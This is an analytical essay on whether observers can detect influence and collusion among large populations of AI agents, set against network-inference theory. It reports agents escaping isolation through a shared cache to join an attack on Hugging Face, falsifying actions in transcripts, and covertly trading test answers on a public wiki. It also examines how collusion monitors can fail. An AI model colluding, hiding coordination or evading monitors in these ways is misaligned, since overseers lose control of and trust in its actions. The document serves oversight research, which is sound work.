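Gene regulation is a natural test for methods that infer interactions, because biologists can disturb individual genes and measure how the others respond in single cells. *CausalBench* (2022) is a benchmark built on more than 400,000 measurements under such interventions. Nobody has a complete list of the true interactions, so the benchmark scores how well each method recovers strong effects of interventions and how many causal relationships it misses.

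In this benchmark, methods that used interventions did no better than methods that used only observations, even though interventions can in theory make a hard inference problem easy. Methods based on causal theory also did no better than others. These methods' results on synthetic data were poor predictors of their results on real cells.

The extra information from interventions can't have made the problem harder in principle, since a method can ignore it. Either the interventions added little usable information, perhaps because the measurements are noisy, or the methods failed to exploit it. If the methods failed, the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was wrong assumptions about cells, unmeasured genes and molecules, or approximations made to reduce computing time.

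For networks of pairwise influence, a major difficulty is choosing how many links to infer. The usual approach penalises the total strength of the links and sets the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. Peixoto (2024), in *Network reconstruction via the minimum description length principle*, instead chooses the links that minimise description length. This method was consistently more accurate on artificial and empirical networks. The gain came from a better criterion for which links to keep, so at least part of the earlier error was statistical.

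Peixoto also applied the method to samples of microbial communities with between 10,000 and 100,000 species. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out pairwise reconstruction, even with the roughly five billion possible pairs among 100,000 species. It could rule out reconstructing joint effects among six or eight species at a time, because there are far more possible groups of that size than pairs.

### Telling the causes apart

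The table lists signs that point to each cause when a researcher has a trustworthy answer for comparison. "Fits better" means "has a higher total probability under the model", as in the test by Decelle and colleagues.

| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Too little data | The program's answer fits better than the truth, but this changes when more data arrive |
| Wrong model | The program's answer fits better than the truth, however much data there is |
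| Hidden units | Inferred links disappear when the researcher records more units, or an intervention doesn't have the predicted effect |
| Computation | The truth fits better, but searches from other starting points don't find it |

The model is wrong for the karate club network. The network is so small that random sampling is practically exact, and sampling gives the same two divisions as belief propagation, so computing time isn't the problem. Decelle and colleagues also fitted a model with four groups and used it to generate an artificial network. The fit stopped improving at about four groups for the artificial network but kept improving with more groups for the real club, because members within each group still differed more than the model allows.

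Experiments seldom isolate computation as the cause of failure. The clear cases, such as the five-colour problem and planted cliques, are simulations. On real networks, the usual evidence of failure is a poor match with labels or a low benchmark score, which any of the four causes could produce.

A researcher without trustworthy labels can still get the main advantage of a simulation, a known group to look for, by adding an artificial group to the real network and running the program on the result. If the program misses the added group, and the division that includes it fits better than the one the program returned, the search is at fault, at least for groups of that size and density.

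## Could observers of AI agents meet these barriers?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Companies run thousands of agents at once, and an observer may want to know which ones influence each other or act as a group. These are the same kinds of problem as learning an interaction graph or finding a planted clique. But no published study seems to state or test a computational-statistical gap for a population of AI agents, so any claim that their observers would face one is an inference from theory about other systems.

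The nearest formal result is about opinion networks in general. *On the Limits of PAC Learning of Networks from Opinion Dynamics* (Chistikov, Estrada and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that hold one of two opinions and all update at the same time. An agent changes its opinion if more than half of its influencers disagree with it. The observer sees random examples of everyone's opinions and whether a particular agent then changed its own. The observer's task is to find a set of influencers that explains the changes. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a set for every distribution of examples, unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm.

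This is a gap in the worst case, and typical networks seem much easier. In 98.13% of trials on random networks of 10 to 50 agents, a greedy program found a set of influencers that fitted all the examples, though not necessarily the true set. An observer who only wants to predict opinion changes can avoid the hard part, because linear programming quickly finds numerical weights for the agents that fit the examples. The difficulty also depends on the rule for changing opinions. If an agent changes its opinion only when all its influencers disagree with it, finding a set that fits takes about mn² steps for m examples and n agents.

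### Reconstructing a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software cache. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed account of how these agents worked together, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

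The investigators relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the messages named both the sender and the intended reader. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time.

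Records like these let investigators look up much of what they would otherwise have to infer. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the board's address, not by looking for a pattern in the agents' behaviour. The investigators could then follow instructions from one agent to the next. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

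Access to data limited the investigation before computing time did. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. If they had come from a random 30% of the agents, they would have included both the writer's and the reader's side of only about 9% of exchanges. The investigators could work out the chronology of the agents' large joint projects only after OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts.

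The investigators also used about $400,000 worth of AI services, mostly to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. But the computation needed to read text grows in proportion to its length, whereas the computation needed for the searches behind a computational-statistical gap grows much faster than the data. The AI models that did most of the reading also made mistakes, some of which took the investigators a while to notice.

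### Public traces

Outside researchers usually have to work with what agents leave on public websites. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to timed research questions. This went on for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters reported that independent researchers discovered it in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Volunteers soon found more sites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026), so an outsider's record may lack entire channels of communication.

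*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested the wiki's edit history for coordination. It checked whether pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first version of the test seemed to show coordination, with a p-value of about 0.0005. But the program had discarded all pairs by the same agent before the test, so this result was guaranteed. In the corrected version, 88.55% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, which was significantly less than chance would predict. The agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page.

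The timing of the edits suggested that the agents were not coordinating, but anyone could see coordination by reading the text. Of all the edits, 31.6% contained language typical of messages between agents, such as requests for the status of a round. Murtuza warns that the timing test has little power. With 606 similarly active agents, nearly all random pairs of edits come from different agents anyway, which leaves hardly any room for an excess of such pairs.

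Pairs of edits are also far from independent. A page with 1,000 edits in one day contributes about 500,000 pairs, and each edit appears in 999 of them. When Murtuza added eight busy pages that the main test had left out, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513.

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, gives outsiders a much fuller record. It has over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), and their posts and replies are public. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyses the platform's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 115,031 comments, 93.5% of which received no reply. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) covers a network with tens of thousands of participants and hundreds of thousands of directed interactions.

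An observer can draw this graph without inferring anything, but a reply doesn't prove influence, and the graph depends on what counts as a link. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) therefore analyses two versions, one based on taking part in the same discussions and the other on comments from one agent to another. Holtz also found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of widely used templates. Two agents that post the same template look closely connected, even if both copied it from another source and never read each other's posts.

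### Inferring influence from outputs

Other researchers have looked for coordination in agents' outputs alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran 600 groups of ten agents, all running GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent proposed a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

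One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X(k) now; V next),

where V is the error in the group's total, X(k) is agent k's guess, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the total helps predict the next total better than the separate guesses can account for.

Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But combining the evidence from all the groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen when many groups show an effect too weak to be significant in any one of them. An observer could then be sure that agents coordinate in some groups without being able to say which. The cause is a shortage of data in each group. Computing time is not the limit, since ten agents form only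 45 pairs and 120 triples.

The measure S can respond to joint effects among any number of agents, but overlapping information among the agents can hide those effects. Riedl's more detailed measures cover only pairs and triples, and Riedl notes that the pairwise measures are bound to miss effects that involve more than two agents. In two of the three experimental conditions, triples predicted the group's error hardly better than the best pair did.

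*Physics of Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that pairwise influence can describe AI agents well. It uses a version of the Ising model in which an agent's yes-or-no opinion depends on its own bias and on pressure from the agents it communicates with. The fitted model predicted how groups would behave on new questions and on types of network not used for fitting. If this holds more widely, the fast methods for learning pairwise systems should work for many agent populations. But the study didn't test whether those methods could find the links between agents, because the communication network was already known.

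Several experiments measure the strength of influence after a known contact. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compares a model's choices between two options before and after it interacts with another model. Repeating both rounds many times separates influence from the randomness in the model's answers. The score is 0 if the contact changes nothing and 1 if the model always revises its answer. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studies mixed groups of people and AI agents, and counts member A as influencing member B if B's wording moves towards A's after they interact.

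Two other methods need detailed logs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) computes a table of influences for every round. *CASPIAN* (2026) estimates whether one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes a separate estimate for each channel, including shared memory and tool use.

An observer can sometimes recover the links without a log. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reconstructed the communication structure of agent systems by querying them only from outside. Across five layouts and three software frameworks, its F1 score for the links averaged 0.939, where 1 means finding every link and adding no false ones. The layouts were regular, such as chains, stars and rings, so this result doesn't show how well the approach would work on a large, irregular population.

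### Which theory applies to which observer

The table pairs each kind of access an observer might have with the closest theory. The last column is an inference, because nobody has tested these barriers on AI agents.

| The observer has | Closest theory | Where a computational barrier could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Full message logs | Planted clique, community detection | Small or numerous groups, if only the pattern of links is informative |
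| Independent snapshots of outputs | Ising models and other Markov random fields | Joint effects of several agents |
| Outputs over time | Glauber dynamics, cascades | Joint effects, if agents update together or the observer samples too slowly |
| Outputs over time and the power to intervene | Experiments on one unit or group at a time | Few known cases, if the observer can repeat the same situation |

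*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) models a network in which one randomly chosen agent updates its response while all the others keep theirs. Glauber dynamics has the same form, and when it is observed over time, a fast algorithm can learn joint effects that are hard to find in snapshots. But the algorithm's guarantee assumes that an agent responds only to its neighbours' current states. A language model may also respond to something it read much earlier, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over.

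*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) states a detection problem much like the ones in the theory. While a group of agents works toward a decision, a monitor must judge whether nobody is colluding or a hidden subset has been colluding since some round. The monitor also names suspects, which corresponds to recovery. Unlike the null model in planted clique, which is pure noise, this one includes agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. In planted clique, any group that stands out is the planted one, but a monitor of AI agents could find every group and still not know which ones are colluding. More computing time alone wouldn't necessarily help.

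### What would create a gap

The closest analogue of planted clique in a message log would be a small, densely linked group in a dense background. If half of all pairs among n agents communicate, a group much smaller than √n should be hard to find from the links alone. But most agents probably have far fewer contacts, and in sparse networks a search for small, densely linked patterns can reveal much smaller groups.

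A large number of groups could also create a gap, as in community detection. But for 10,000 agents in 50 hidden teams, where each agent has about 400 contacts, exhaustive search beats the known fast methods only over a narrow range. A single message that mentions a team's task might also reveal more than the whole pattern of contacts.

Joint effects could produce a much wider gap. Suppose one agent's yes-or-no output depends on the parity of six other agents' outputs. A search through every possible set of six would have to check about a million times as many sets among 10,000 agents as among 1,000. The barrier is this high only if no smaller set of agents shows any effect. The results of Riedl and of *Physics of Agents* suggest that this is unusual, although neither includes a test for the combined effect of six particular agents.

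Hidden common causes are a more likely problem. Many agents run on the same underlying language model. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the July attack used one model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that shared training data or similar architectures can make agents look coordinated when they are not. Two copies of a model may give the same answers whether or not they have communicated, so an observer who sees only their outputs may be unable to tell whether they did, even with unlimited computing time.

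A shared model therefore mainly creates a statistical limit. It adds a computational barrier only if several hidden causes combine into joint effects, as they do in some restricted Boltzmann machines. When many agents copy one hidden source, fast algorithms can find which agents depend on it.

### A coordinated group among 10,000 agents

In a simple example, the planted clique problem seems to apply directly to AI agents. An observer asks 10,000 agents the same 101 yes-or-no questions and counts how many answers each of the roughly 50 million pairs has in common. The observer links two agents if their count is above the median, so half of all pairs have a link, as in G(n, 1/2).

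Now suppose that 25 agents coordinate their answers closely enough for all 300 pairs among them to exceed the median. They form a clique of 25, which is larger than the biggest clique expected by chance in G(n, 1/2), about 21 members. Exhaustive search would identify the group, but the best greedy search in the planted clique experiments found no cliques of 25 at this graph size, though it found some of 30. The observer therefore seems to have enough data to identify the group but no practical way to do it.

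This conclusion is wrong, partly because similarities are not independent. If agent A resembles both B and C, then B and C tend to resemble each other. Suppose all 10,000 agents answer by flipping fair coins, so there is no coordination. If A has links to B and C, the chance of a link between B and C is about 52.5% instead of 50%. Over 167 billion triples, this small difference raises the expected signed triangle count from zero to about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times the count's standard deviation in G(n, 1/2). A planted clique of 200 would raise the count by only about three standard deviations. A test designed for G(n, 1/2) would therefore almost certainly indicate a hidden group when none exists.

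Shared base models distort the graph even more. Suppose half the agents use one model and half use another, and any two agents with the same model are more similar than any two with different models. The graph links the 24,997,500 pairs above the median, and 24,995,000 of these are same-model pairs. It therefore consists of two cliques of 5,000 agents each, plus 2,500 links between them. A coordinated group of 25 agents that use the same model adds no links, because its members are already linked to each other as part of one clique.

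The example also makes the problem look harder than it is, because raw scores contain more information than links. Two agents that share 85 of 101 answers get the same link as two that share 51. But if agents answered independently by coin flips, the chance that any of the 50 million pairs would share 85 or more is below 1 in 10,000. If pairs in the group agree that often, the observer can find the group just by sorting all pairs by score.

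When coordination is weaker, the observer needs to ask more questions, but the search does not become harder. Suppose two members of the group give the same answer 60% of the time. Over 101 questions, they share about 61 answers, and many unrelated pairs share at least as many. Over 1,000 questions, they share about 600, and the chance that any unrelated pair shares that many is less than 1%. Sorting the pairs by the number of answers they share would then reveal roughly half of the links within the group, which is enough to identify its members. This requires about 50 billion comparisons of single answers, which take less than a minute at a billion per second. In planted clique, by contrast, the observer gets one yes-or-no fact about each pair and cannot collect more.

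Real agents don't answer at random, so an observer would have to compare each pair with unconnected agents that use the same model. Sorting pairs also works only if the coordination is visible in the answers of two agents at a time. It would miss coordination that appears only in the parity of six agents' answers, however many questions the observer asked.

### How much scale, access and replay matter

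Scale alone is a weak reason to expect a barrier. Moltbook's two million agents form about 2 trillion pairs, and a program could check them all in about half an hour at a billion per second. Checking all triples at the same rate would take 42 years. A large population is therefore a serious computational problem mainly when the observer has to look for joint effects, or when only the links are informative.

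Missing records make joint effects even harder to detect. If an observer has data on a random 90% of the agents, the chance that the data include all seven agents involved in a six-agent parity is only 48%. If even one is missing, snapshots of the others look completely unrelated, and no amount of computation will help. Agents may also conceal their coordination, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had falsified.

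The strongest argument against a barrier is that AI agents are easier to record and experiment on than people. A company can log every message with its sender and time, and in some systems it can save an agent's state and rerun the agent with one input changed. If the observer can also set the agents' outputs and hold everything else fixed, such reruns would reveal even a six-agent parity. But it may be impossible to rerun an agent that uses the live internet under exactly the same conditions.

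Computation is therefore most likely to be the obstacle when an outsider has many snapshots of outputs but no message text and no way to intervene, and is looking for a joint effect that cannot be detected in smaller groups. No case documented so far fits this description. Murtuza's difficulties came from ambiguous and badly linked records, and METR was first limited by incomplete transcripts. Even with nearly complete transcripts, METR's investigators could not rerun the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.
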